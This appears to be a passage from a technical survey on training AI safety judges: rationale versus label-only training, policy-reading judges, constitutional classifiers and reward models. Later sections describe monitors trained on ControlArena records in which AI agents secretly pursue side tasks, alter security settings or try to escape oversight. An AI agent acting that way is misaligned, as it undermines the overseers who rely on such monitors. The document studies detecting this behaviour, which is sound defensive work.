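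The dual-mode judge helps separate the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them when judging. On OpenAI Moderation, it scored 0.796 without writing a rationale, slightly higher than when it wrote one. On XSTest, it scored 0.925 without writing one, which preserved most of its improvement over the label-only judge. The gains on these two sets therefore came mainly from training on rationales.

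The drop on Aegis replies, by contrast, seems to come from writing out a rationale. The same dual-mode judge scored 0.812 when it gave only its verdict and 0.757 when it wrote a rationale first.

Rationale length probably matters here. Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its rationales from about 300 tokens to one sentence of about 15 tokens. A judge trained on the short versions scored 0.805 on Aegis replies and averaged 0.841 overall, the same overall average as with full rationales.

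Results for Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model, were more favourable to rationales but less favourable to dual mode. Rationales raised the overall average from 0.807 to 0.830. The dual-mode judge scored 0.830 when it wrote a rationale but 0.816 when it didn't, so it kept less than half of the gain when it answered without one.

*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a judge that was trained on rationales but did not write them in use. Its average F1 on requests and replies fell from 0.856 with label-only training to 0.828 when every training item had a rationale. A random mixture of items with and without rationales recovered some of this loss but still left the judge below the label-only baseline. The average rose slightly above the baseline, to 0.860, only when the borderline items had rationales and the remaining data was a mixture. *DT-Guard* attributes the loss to a mismatch between the format in training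 and the format in use. NVIDIA's judge may have avoided such a loss because a marker indicated which format to produce.

### Attempts to go beyond imitation

Sreedhar and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge writes several answers to the same item, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended on whether the labels were correct, so the judge could develop its own reasoning.

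Across many settings, no judge trained this way did as well as those that imitated DeepSeek-R1. The best run started from a judge trained on 5,000 rationales and used items that a judge had sometimes got wrong. It gained about 1% on JailbreakBench replies but lost between 1% and 2% on every other task, for an overall loss of 1.1%. Giving the difficult items extra weight in a second round of ordinary fine-tuning worked better, raising the average by about half a point. The experiment had no control with a second round on random items, so the extra training alone could explain that gain.

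### Custom policies

The largest average gain in the NVIDIA study was on policies that the judge hadn't seen in training. Rationales raised the Llama judge's score over DynaGuardrail and CoSA together from 0.845 to 0.878. Nearly all of this gain came from CoSA, where a policy can permit things that the training labels treat as harmful.

| Policy | Label-only | Rationales | Dual mode, verdict only | Dual mode, rationale first |
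|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail: no financial advice | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.828 |
| DynaGuardrail: general safety | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.893 |
| DynaGuardrail: prompt injection | 0.920 | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.902 |
| DynaGuardrail: no tax advice | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.863 |
| CoSA: games | 0.720 | 0.865 | 0.765 | 0.867 |
| CoSA: prosecutor | 0.733 | 0.788 | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| CoSA: books | 0.850 | 0.947 | 0.878 | 0.905 |
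| CoSA: language | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.944 |
| CoSA: film | 0.808 | 0.839 | 0.826 | 0.811 |

On DynaGuardrail, the label-only judge scored higher than the judge trained on rationales in three of the four categories, averaging 0.885 to the other's 0.876. The paper misprints the label-only average as 0.871, which makes it look like the lower of the two. The dual-mode judge did better in all four categories when it gave only a verdict.

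On CoSA, training with rationales raised the average from 0.818 to 0.882, with the largest gain in the games setting. Writing a rationale did help here, as the dual-mode judge averaged 0.865 with one and 0.832 with only a verdict. One-sentence rationales averaged 0.837, so length also mattered more here than on any other test.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary training teaches a judge to flag slurs, and a judge that first writes out what the game's policy allows is less likely to flag them by default. A ban on tax advice doesn't contradict anything the judge has learned, so writing out that rule would help less. But CoSA scores are noisy. Across repeated runs of the same rationale-trained judge, their standard deviation was 0.020, compared with 0.006 on DynaGuardrail.

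The gain was also much smaller for Gemma, whose overall score on custom policies rose from 0.831 to 0.834. Rationales raised its score on prompt injection from 0.826 to 0.916 but lowered its score on tax advice from 0.874 to 0.745. The dual-mode version of Gemma scored 0.874 on tax advice when it gave only a verdict and 0.729 when it wrote a rationale, which again suggests that writing the rationale caused the drop.

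Sreedhar and colleagues improved a Llama judge further by adding 1,080 training dialogues in which a chatbot has instructions about what it may discuss and the judge decides whether each user message is on topic. With rationales for these dialogues as well, the judge's CoSA average rose from 0.862 to 0.909. They didn't train a label-only judge on the same dialogues, and practice at following varied instructions might have helped such a judge just as much.

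### Do rationales reduce the data a judge needs?

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that judges trained on rationales need far less data than label-only judges. They trained rationale judges on datasets of several sizes, using the same number of passes through the data for each.

| Training examples with rationales | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.774 |
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
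| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| All of WildGuardMix | 0.841 |

The rationale judge's scores level off at 5,000 examples, which is useful to anyone paying for rationales. But the study didn't train label-only judges on 500 or 5,000 examples, and with 5,000 they might also have come close to their full-dataset score of 0.832. With 500 examples, the rationale judge did worse than the base model did before training. A separate run on 500 examples reached 0.828, but it made 50 passes through them instead of five.

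*ThinkGuard* compares versions of Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) fine-tuned on up to 15,000 BeaverTails examples, with and without critiques from stronger models. On BeaverTails test items, critiques gave only a slight advantage with 3,000 or 6,000 examples. With 15,000, the label-only judge had the higher F1 (83.7 against 82.3), while the judge trained on critiques was one point ahead on macro F1, which gives every harm category equal weight. If rationales helped mainly by reducing the training data needed, their advantage should have been clearest in the smallest samples.

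### Critiques after the verdict

ThinkGuard gives its verdict first and its critique in a second turn, so the critique can't influence the verdict when the model is in use. The researchers also tried the opposite order. With 15,000 examples, accuracy on BeaverTails was 81.2% with the verdict first and 78.1% with the critique first. This agrees with what Wadhwa and colleagues found on commonsense questions.

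Training with rationales compared more favourably with label-only training on other datasets. The table also gives AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A judge can't raise its AUPRC just by flagging more or fewer items.

| Test set | F1, label-only | F1, with critiques | AUPRC, label-only | AUPRC, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
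| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

Training on critiques did not clearly improve results on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, but it greatly improved them on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. Both AUPRC and F1 rose on those two sets, so the judge had become better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. This supports the idea that rationales can improve what a judge learns even if it doesn't use them to reach its verdict.

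OpenAI Moderation is the exception, although NVIDIA's judge gained most on it. Llama Guard 3 scored 77.2 there before any fine-tuning on BeaverTails, and both kinds of training lowered that score slightly. Whether rationales help seems to depend on the base model and the training data as well as the test dataset.

### A stated intent instead of free reasoning

Perhaps only one part of a rationale is useful. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a one-sentence statement of what the user wants helps more than open-ended reasoning.

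The AIMS dataset consists of WildGuardMix requests that were hard for a group of classifiers to judge. About 70% of them were adversarial, meaning someone wrote them to deceive a safety system. Six students described the intent behind each request and labelled the request for harm, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests. For example, one request was for shooting tips in a dystopian role-play, and the annotator wrote that the user wanted to improve their aim in a video game.

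Ferrao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on AIMS and tested it on data from ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0.

| Output | F1 before training | F1 after training on AIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.631 | 0.668 |
| Intent, then label | 0.670 | 0.750 |

The gain of 0.082 over label-only training is large for such short rationales. Asking the untrained model to state the intent raised F1 by 0.039, so part of the gain came from the output format. Ferrao and colleagues chose each trained model's learning rate by its score on these data, so both trained scores are probably a little high.

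To compare intents with free reasoning, they had four teacher models write rationales for three student models, making 12 teacher-student pairs. In one condition, the student learned to write reasoning and a label. In the other two, it also learned to state an intent, written either by the teacher or by a human annotator. A version with intents did better than reasoning alone in nine of the 12 pairs. This is weak evidence that intents help, because if all three conditions were equally good, one of the two with intents would come out on top in about eight pairs by chance.

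Another experiment gives clearer evidence. It kept the teacher and student models and the requests the same, and replaced WildGuardMix's original labels with the students' labels, which differed on more than a quarter of the requests. This raised average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' intents raised it to 0.822, so half of the improvement came from correcting the labels.

### Rewarding the right intent

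Ferrao and colleagues had more success with GRPO than NVIDIA did. They started from Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning and had it write reasoning, an intent and a label. In one run, the reward depended only on the format and the label. In the other, a second model also compared the stated intent with the human one, and the reward was lower if they didn't match.

| Test set | Reward for the label | Reward for the label and intent |
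|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| **Average** | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The judge rewarded for writing accurate intents did worse than the other judge on WildGuardMix, the source of its training data, and better on ToxicChat and XSTest. Both judges wrote intents, so the difference came from the reward. XSTest suits this method because it includes questions with an obviously innocent purpose, such as how to kill a Python process.

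Preference training was less reliable. Ferrao and colleagues trained judges to reject intents that had led to the wrong label, and the version they selected averaged 0.812, up from 0.792 before this training. But over ten repetitions with different sets of rejected intents, the mean was 0.795.

The fine-tuned judge's errors suggest why imitation alone may not be enough. It often gave a request's cover story as the user's intent. For example, given a request to describe how to make a supposedly harmless substance similar to the poison ricin, it left out the comparison with ricin and labelled the request safe.

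In other cases, the fine-tuned judge had learned to state the user's intent correctly but did not use it to reach its verdict, which was wrong. For example, one user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. Both judges stated almost the same intent, but the fine-tuned judge labelled the question harmful, while the judge trained with rewards labelled it safe.

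### Where the gains appear

The averages below, in F1 points, show whether rationales helped more on new sources than on the training source. The judges in each row share a base model and training items.

| Judge | Change on the training source | Change on new sources |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-8B | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| NVIDIA's Gemma-3-4B | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| ThinkGuard | −1.4 | +4.1 |

All three judges gained more on new sources, though the difference for Llama is too small to mean much. ARBITER's ablation found no such difference. These are F1 scores at whatever threshold each judge used, and *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can improve accuracy while reducing recall at low false positive rates.

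Part of the gain on new sources may come from preserving abilities that label-only training damages. Before any training as a judge, Gemma scored 0.713 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.718 on ToxicChat. Label-only training on WildGuardMix lowered these scores to 0.657 and 0.672, while training with rationales raised them to 0.758 and 0.727. Avoiding these drops accounts for more than half of the advantage of training with rationales on OpenAI Moderation and most of it on ToxicChat. This can't explain the result on CoSA, where label-only training barely lowered Llama's score and training with rationales still raised it.

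The gains also depend on how the test data differs from the training data. Scores on ToxicChat rose in every comparison, although by less than a point for Llama. On XSTest, which has an unfamiliar style, Llama improved clearly but Gemma improved by only 0.008. Both of NVIDIA's models improved on policies that contradict the training labels, but there was no average gain on the more conventional policies in DynaGuardrail. Scores on Aegis 2.0 requests hardly changed for either model, perhaps because these requests are simpler than those in WildGuardMix and cover many of the same harms.

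None of these experiments withheld a category of harm from training or tested the judges on the actions of AI agents. Where the judges improved on data from new sources, they therefore mostly got better at recognising familiar harms.

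## Applying new rules: written policies and constitutions

When developers notice a new kind of harm, they can write a rule against it. A judge that reads policies can apply the rule immediately. If the judge doesn't read policies, developers can use the rule to generate labelled examples to train it on. In both cases, people have already done part of the detection by noticing the harm.

### What a policy-reading judge has to do

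Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, define the task for policy-reading judges of AI agents. The judge receives a list of rules as a trusted instruction. It receives the record of the agent's behaviour separately, as untrusted text, so that it treats any commands inside the record as evidence and doesn't obey them. It then writes an explanation and lists the rules that the agent broke:

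$$S(p, c) = \{\, r \in p : \text{record } c \text{ shows a violation of rule } r \,\}$$

A verdict can depend on a rule's exact wording. If an agent tries to delete a company's backups and the system rejects the command, the agent has broken a rule against attempting to delete backups but not a rule against deleting them.

Under this definition, applying a new policy correctly also differs from recognising a harm that no policy names, because the set $S$ can contain only rules in $p$. If an agent does something harmful that no rule covers, the correct answer is "no violation", so a judge that followed its policy perfectly would miss every such harm. A catch-all rule, such as a ban on anything likely to cause serious injury, helps only in part, because the judge still has to work out what could cause serious injury.

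### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in sizes of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both models are further-trained versions of its open gpt-oss models and reason about the supplied policy before giving a verdict. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI Moderation (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
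|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The accuracy figures in the first column are low because a model gets credit for an item only if its verdict is right under every policy supplied. A judge that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%.

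The extra training raised accuracy on this test by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. It raised accuracy on the two public datasets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points, so it helped most where the models had to keep several sets of rules apart. But the base models also reason before they answer, so the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the policies in its internal test were new to the models.

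OpenAI also cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. A written policy is therefore most useful after someone has described a harm but before anyone has collected labels for it.

On *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe professional tasks for AI agents, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 50.5% of the unsafe tasks with a policy written to match the benchmark's own criteria. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of categories, detected 10.9%. *SafePro* credits both the custom policy and the explicit reasoning, but the two models also differ in size and training, so it isn't clear how much either contributed.

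### Does the judge follow the rules it reads?

A judge can score well on a policy test without using the policy if it has learned what violations usually look like. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting the rule that an item violates and keeping the others, which changes the correct verdict to "safe".

| Judge | F1 with the full policy | Verdict changes to "safe" when the rule is gone |
|---|---|---|
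| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

DynaGuard is a guard model built to judge text against user-defined policies, yet it adjusted to the rule change least often. In most cases it kept flagging items that no remaining rule forbade. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules, although their order shouldn't matter. The general-purpose Qwen model kept its accuracy when it reasoned before answering (77.3% before the shuffle and 77.7% after).

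Qwen was clearly better at applying the rules it had when it wrote out its reasoning. This fits NVIDIA's results, where writing a rationale helped most on policies that contradicted the training labels. However, the Qwen experiment compared the same model with and without written reasoning, and did not test the effect of training on rationales.

DynaGuard's failure may be desirable to someone worried about unnamed harms. Once the researchers delete a rule, an item that broke it becomes an example of a harm that the policy doesn't mention. A judge that still flags the item disobeys the policy, but it also does what a developer would want if the rule had been left out by mistake. A single score can't count both flagging the item and following the policy as correct.

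Feng and colleagues designed their training data to make a judge attend to the policy. In some examples they kept the agent's behaviour fixed and changed a permission, threshold or exception so that the correct verdict changed too. In others they kept the policy and changed what the agent did. Every example came with an explanation and the full list of violated rules. After supervised training on this data, reinforcement learning rewarded correct lists of violations. AdaGuard's training gave the verdict two-thirds of the weight in this stage, however long the explanation was, which keeps long rationales from outweighing the verdict.

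They tested the result on 1,000 examples of their own and on DynaBench, a set of conversations and policies published with DynaGuard. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

| Judge | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2, a general chatbot model | 76.1% | 83.1% |

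Each specialised 8-billion-parameter judge did better on the test that came with it. Every input included the policy to be applied, so if the judges had learned a general skill of applying rules, their scores should have differed less between the tests. The smallest AdaGuard model scored close to chance on DynaBench, despite scoring 82.6% on its own test. GPT-5.2, which had no special training as a judge, showed the smallest difference between the two tests.

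Feng and colleagues say that their results don't establish transfer to new policies without further training. They also didn't train a version without explanations, and the reward didn't depend on whether an explanation was true, so their results can't show whether AdaGuard's rationales helped.

Pham and colleagues found a similar limit when they added written policies to the training data of their small guard model. Its score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but the added policies came from the same area of safety as that benchmark. The gains on ATBench's agent logs and on DynaBench were small.

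Long policies are also difficult for judges. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for custom policies, found that the gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when they judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, than when they had to apply the whole policy. *RePolicy* (2026) has the judge find the relevant policies itself. The judge reads short descriptions of the policies in a library, retrieves the full text of those that seem to apply, and then writes a rationale and a verdict. This keeps the input short, but if no policy in the library covers a harm, the judge has nothing relevant to retrieve.

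*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image moderation, separates these abilities more cleanly. It scores a judge separately on policy families used in training and on policy definitions held out from training. Both parts use pairs of cases in which changing the policy changes the right answer.

### RSafe: rewarding verdicts without supplying rationales

The judges in earlier comparisons mostly learned to copy a teacher's rationales. Zheng and colleagues gave RSafe none to copy. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chatbot model, and told it to reason step by step about a list of 18 harm categories before answering "safe" or "unsafe". For each of about 10,000 training items, the model wrote four answers. Its reward was

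$$\rho = \alpha \times \text{format} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{correct verdict}$$

where the format term is 1 if the model put its reasoning and verdict in the required places. If one answer in four had the right verdict, GRPO reinforced everything in that answer, including its reasoning. This spares the model from imitating arguments for a known label, but a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument.

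Zheng and colleagues compared F1 scores for the full method, a version without reinforcement learning, and a version without reasoning.

| Test set | No reinforcement learning | No reasoning | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Aegis | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
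| XSTest replies | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |
| **Average** | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.818 |

RSafe beats the version without reasoning by about 0.10 on average, and more than half of that lead comes from XSTest. The version without reasoning is also a weak baseline, since it scored barely higher than the model that had no reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't include ordinary supervised training on the same 10,000 labels, which is the usual way to build a label-only judge.

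Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on new harms in WildGuardMix, once with RSafe's usual 18 categories and once with WildGuardMix's own list. The recall and false positive rates below are estimates calculated from the accuracy and F1 they report for plain and disguised requests.

| Judge | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.772 | 65% | 4% |
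| RSafe, usual categories | 0.772 | 66% | 4% |
| RSafe, the test's categories | 0.823 | 76% | 7% |

With its usual categories, RSafe was no better overall than Llama Guard, a judge that gives no reasons. It did better on disguised requests and worse on plain ones. Giving RSafe the test's categories raised its recall by about ten percentage points but nearly doubled its false positive rate, so some of the extra recall may come from flagging more readily. Zheng and colleagues don't report testing Llama Guard with those categories, although it can also take a list of categories as input.

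The harms were less new than the paper suggests. Its case studies describe privacy violations and misinformation as missing from RSafe's training categories, but the training instructions list "Privacy & PII" and "Misinformation & Manipulation". They also list intellectual property, which covers the paper's Netflix example. The new list probably helped RSafe by matching the test's definitions more closely.

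One case study shows a risk of naming a category. A user asks for the home address of Clark Kent, who is Superman. With the test's categories, RSafe's reasoning is that the request seems benign but falls under private information, and it flags the request. With its usual categories, its reasoning is that the character is fictional and the request involves no personal information, although the paper prints "unsafe" as the verdict there too. Zheng and colleagues count the flag as the right answer, but the reasoning against it is arguably better.

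They acknowledge that custom policies help only users who can identify and describe what they need to guard against. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) also uses GRPO to train a judge under specific policies, and that judge likewise adapts to new policies through text that a person has to write.

### Constitutions that produce labels

A written rule can also shape a judge that never writes a reason. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained judges to detect requests for information about chemical weapons. They began with a constitution of two lists. One list named harmful topics, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The other named permitted ones, such as common medicines and school chemistry. Training then went as follows:

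1. A language model without safety training wrote requests on the topics in both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model removed accidental refusals.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and reformatting them.
4. They added ordinary harmless conversations and trained the judges on the resulting labels.

The input to the request judge is a short task description, the conversation, and the words "The dialog was". The judge learns to complete the sentence with a single token, either "harmful" or "not". A prompted model that reasoned first used about 230 tokens for the same task.

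The judge of replies doesn't write even one word. It gives a score after every token of the chatbot's reply, so that a service can stop the reply midway. For a reply with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$ and a single label $y$, the training loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y = 1 \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The term $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the model to keep predicting the words of the reply, which helps prevent overfitting. The loss doesn't include reasons for the labels, so the classifiers learn no rationales. The constitution influences them through the choice of training examples.

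Adding examples generated from the permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless text. These examples serve the same purpose as the harmless crossbow question in the weapons example. A judge that flags every mention of a toxic chemical gets the school chemistry questions wrong, so the labels alone push it towards a better rule.

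The same lists limit the judge to a narrow set of harms. The researchers put other harms, including phishing scams and fake IDs, among the topics labelled harmless, to teach the judge to flag only chemical weapons. The judge therefore learns to let a request for a phishing email pass. To cover phishing, its developers would have to change the constitution, generate new data and train the judge again.

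Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers performed best when they were trained from a model with no previous chatbot training. They suggest that safety training gives a chatbot tendencies, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, that interfere with learning a more exact definition of harm.

In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests on disguised requests, these classifiers did better than a larger model that read a description of the harm and reasoned step by step. They also caused fewer extra refusals on ordinary traffic. The larger model had no training as a judge, so the tests compared training on labels with reasoning without training. The result shows that a judge can learn a well-defined rule from enough good examples, without written reasons. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a version on rationales, which might have reduced the number of examples needed.

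Anthropic kept the same approach in the next version. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, again generated training data from a constitution, this time covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new judge reads each reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. They also trained linear probes, which compute a score directly from the chatbot's internal activations:

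$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. In training, the probe averages its scores over a sliding window of tokens so that a single odd word doesn't count as harm. It learns from one label for the whole exchange. A probe can't write a rationale, but Cunningham and colleagues found that adding a probe to an ordinary classifier improved detection.

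### Verdict training that carries over to a new task

The best evidence that label-only training transfers comes from *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026). Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models to answer a written question about a text with a single token, "1" or "0", and used the probability of "1" as the score.

For one training set, a language model wrote about 50,000 conversations from a constitution of things to block and allow, much as in Anthropic's method. Each conversation had a label for whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The test was ControlArena, a set of records in which AI agents do coding jobs. In some records the agent also does something nobody requested, such as changing a security setting, and the judge has to find those records.

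Martin and Roger measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a random dangerous record outscores a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). They then compared the gain from training on cyber harm with the gain from training on other ControlArena records:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{cyber}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{untrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ControlArena}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{untrained}}} \approx 0.75$$

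Training on conversations about hacking therefore gave the judge three-quarters of the improvement it could get from training on the target task. Few experiments on guard models change so much at once. The judge moved from chats to agents' logs, from a user's bad intentions to an AI system's, and from one written question to another. Neither the training data nor the judge's answers contained rationales.

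Training on chemical harm or on the sentiment of film reviews transferred less well to ControlArena, so the similarity between tasks matters. On a second test, where judges had to spot a hidden maths problem in an AI system's reasoning about biology, the model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test. Some of the benefit of verdict training may therefore come from practice at giving verdicts rather than from learning about danger.

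The judge also had help from its instructions, since the ControlArena question describes side tasks, sabotage and attempts to escape oversight, and lists warning signs for each. The experiment shows that a label-only judge can apply a new written rule to an unfamiliar kind of harm, but not that it would have found the dangerous actions without the rule.

Labels from a neighbouring task remained useful even when labels for the target task were available. Adding cyber examples to the ControlArena training data kept improving the results even when cyber examples outnumbered ControlArena ones 14 to 1. Rewording the question, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", didn't change the trained judge's performance, so it hadn't just learned to respond to a particular wording.

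### Better reasoning from training without reasons

Qwen3 models can also reason before they answer. Martin and Roger took the 8-billion-parameter model trained only on one-token verdicts about cyber harm and let it reason before giving a score. Its AUC was 0.94, up from 0.84 before that training. Training on verdicts had improved the model's judgments when it wrote out its reasons, even though the training included no examples of good reasoning.

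Martin and Roger looked for the cause by having models reason about each record eight times. Before classification training, the model mentioned an agent's side task in only some attempts. Afterwards, it mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, and was more likely to give a high suspicion score when it did. Its scores for harmless records rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

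Here, learning to give verdicts improved what the model noticed when it wrote its reasons, which is the reverse of the usual argument for rationale training. If both effects occur, researchers comparing the two methods need to let the label-only judge reason at test time too, or they will credit rationale training with a benefit that labels can also provide.

The experiment also includes a comparison that RSafe lacked. Martin and Roger trained one model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts after reasoning, and another on one-token verdicts from the same ControlArena training set. When both models reasoned during testing, they performed about equally well. The best judge was trained first on one-token verdicts and then by reinforcement learning. Martin and Roger note that they didn't tune the reinforcement learning much, so a better-tuned version might have outperformed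 one-token training.

They also used reasoning without putting rationales in the training data. The model reasoned about unlabelled records before judging them, then trained on only its verdicts, each a single token, and repeated the process. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels.

Nearly all these results come from the Qwen3 family. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model built to reason before every answer, one-token training brought only small and inconsistent gains when the model reasoned. The study also included no judge trained on a teacher's rationales, so it doesn't show whether rationales would have transferred better than labels.

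### When the judge stops reading its instructions

Training on a single question caused two failures. In the first, which Martin and Roger call overflowing, a model trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack also began to answer "yes" for conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. In the second, called sticking, the trained model was asked "Is the user French?" about a cyber conversation and still tended to answer "yes" if the conversation was harmful, although it had answered this question correctly before training.

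Both failures probably happened because the question never changed during training, so the model could get every label right by looking only at the conversation. This is another case of several rules fitting the same labels, since "flag cyberattacks when asked about them", "flag cyberattacks whatever the question" and "flag anything harmful" all score perfectly on data that contains only cyberattacks and harmless chats. Sticking didn't appear on ControlArena, probably because agents' records look so different from the training conversations that the model went back to using its instructions.

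One way to prevent this is to change the rules during training, as Inan and colleagues did for Llama Guard. Martin and Roger used a more general remedy. After training the model on classification, they trained it on ordinary instructions, where it has to read each request to answer it. This largely corrected both failures and made the model only slightly worse at its original task.

The order of training matters because long answers can outweigh a one-token verdict in the training loss, just as long rationales can outweigh a label. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 verdicts with 200,000 instruction examples that averaged about 4,000 tokens each. Much of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the two together, but it remained when they did all the classification training first. In a smaller test, multiplying the loss on the verdicts by 125 also worked.

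Overflowing is an error when the question is about cyberattacks, but in these cases a label-only judge also detected harms that neither its training labels nor its instructions named. Instruction training that taught the judge to answer only the question asked removed most of those detections. A developer who uses this training and also wants to catch chemical harm has to ask the judge about chemical harm explicitly.

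## Judges that grade or compare answers

Some judges grade an answer or choose the better of two, instead of deciding whether one text is harmful. Developers use such judges, called reward models, to train chatbots. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model has to assess safety as well as accuracy and helpfulness, so experiments on them can show whether written critiques help as much with harm as with mathematics, where the judge can check each step in its critique.

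### Turning preferences into scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score $r$. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a judge prefers the first:

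$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose a user asks how to make a neighbour's brakes fail. The model scores a refusal 2.1 and an answer with instructions 0.7. The difference is 1.4, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.4}) \approx 0.80$ that the refusal is preferred. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled preference, so it is 0.22 if the label favours the refusal and 1.62 if it favours the instructions.

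When a reward model compares two answers, only the difference between their scores matters, so adding ten to both would change nothing. The model can therefore rank a refusal above dangerous instructions without having a fixed score below which answers count as harmful. Most tests of reward models report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, but not false positive rates.

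The scalar model is the label-only judge in these experiments. A generative judge writes its judgment as text, usually a critique followed by a score or a choice. In hybrid judges, a scalar layer takes the critique as input and outputs a score.

Two benchmarks appear in most of the comparisons. The safety part of *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a judge favours refusals of dangerous requests but not refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors and avoids favouring an answer for its polished style. RM-Bench has 441 safety items, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

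### Early comparisons on the same pairs

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained scalar and hybrid judges on the same preference pairs, using Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a critique of both. The hybrid learned in three steps:

1. It learned to write critiques by imitating the larger model's.
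2. It wrote its own critiques of all the training answers.
3. It learned to score each answer after reading its own critique, while continuing to practise writing critiques.

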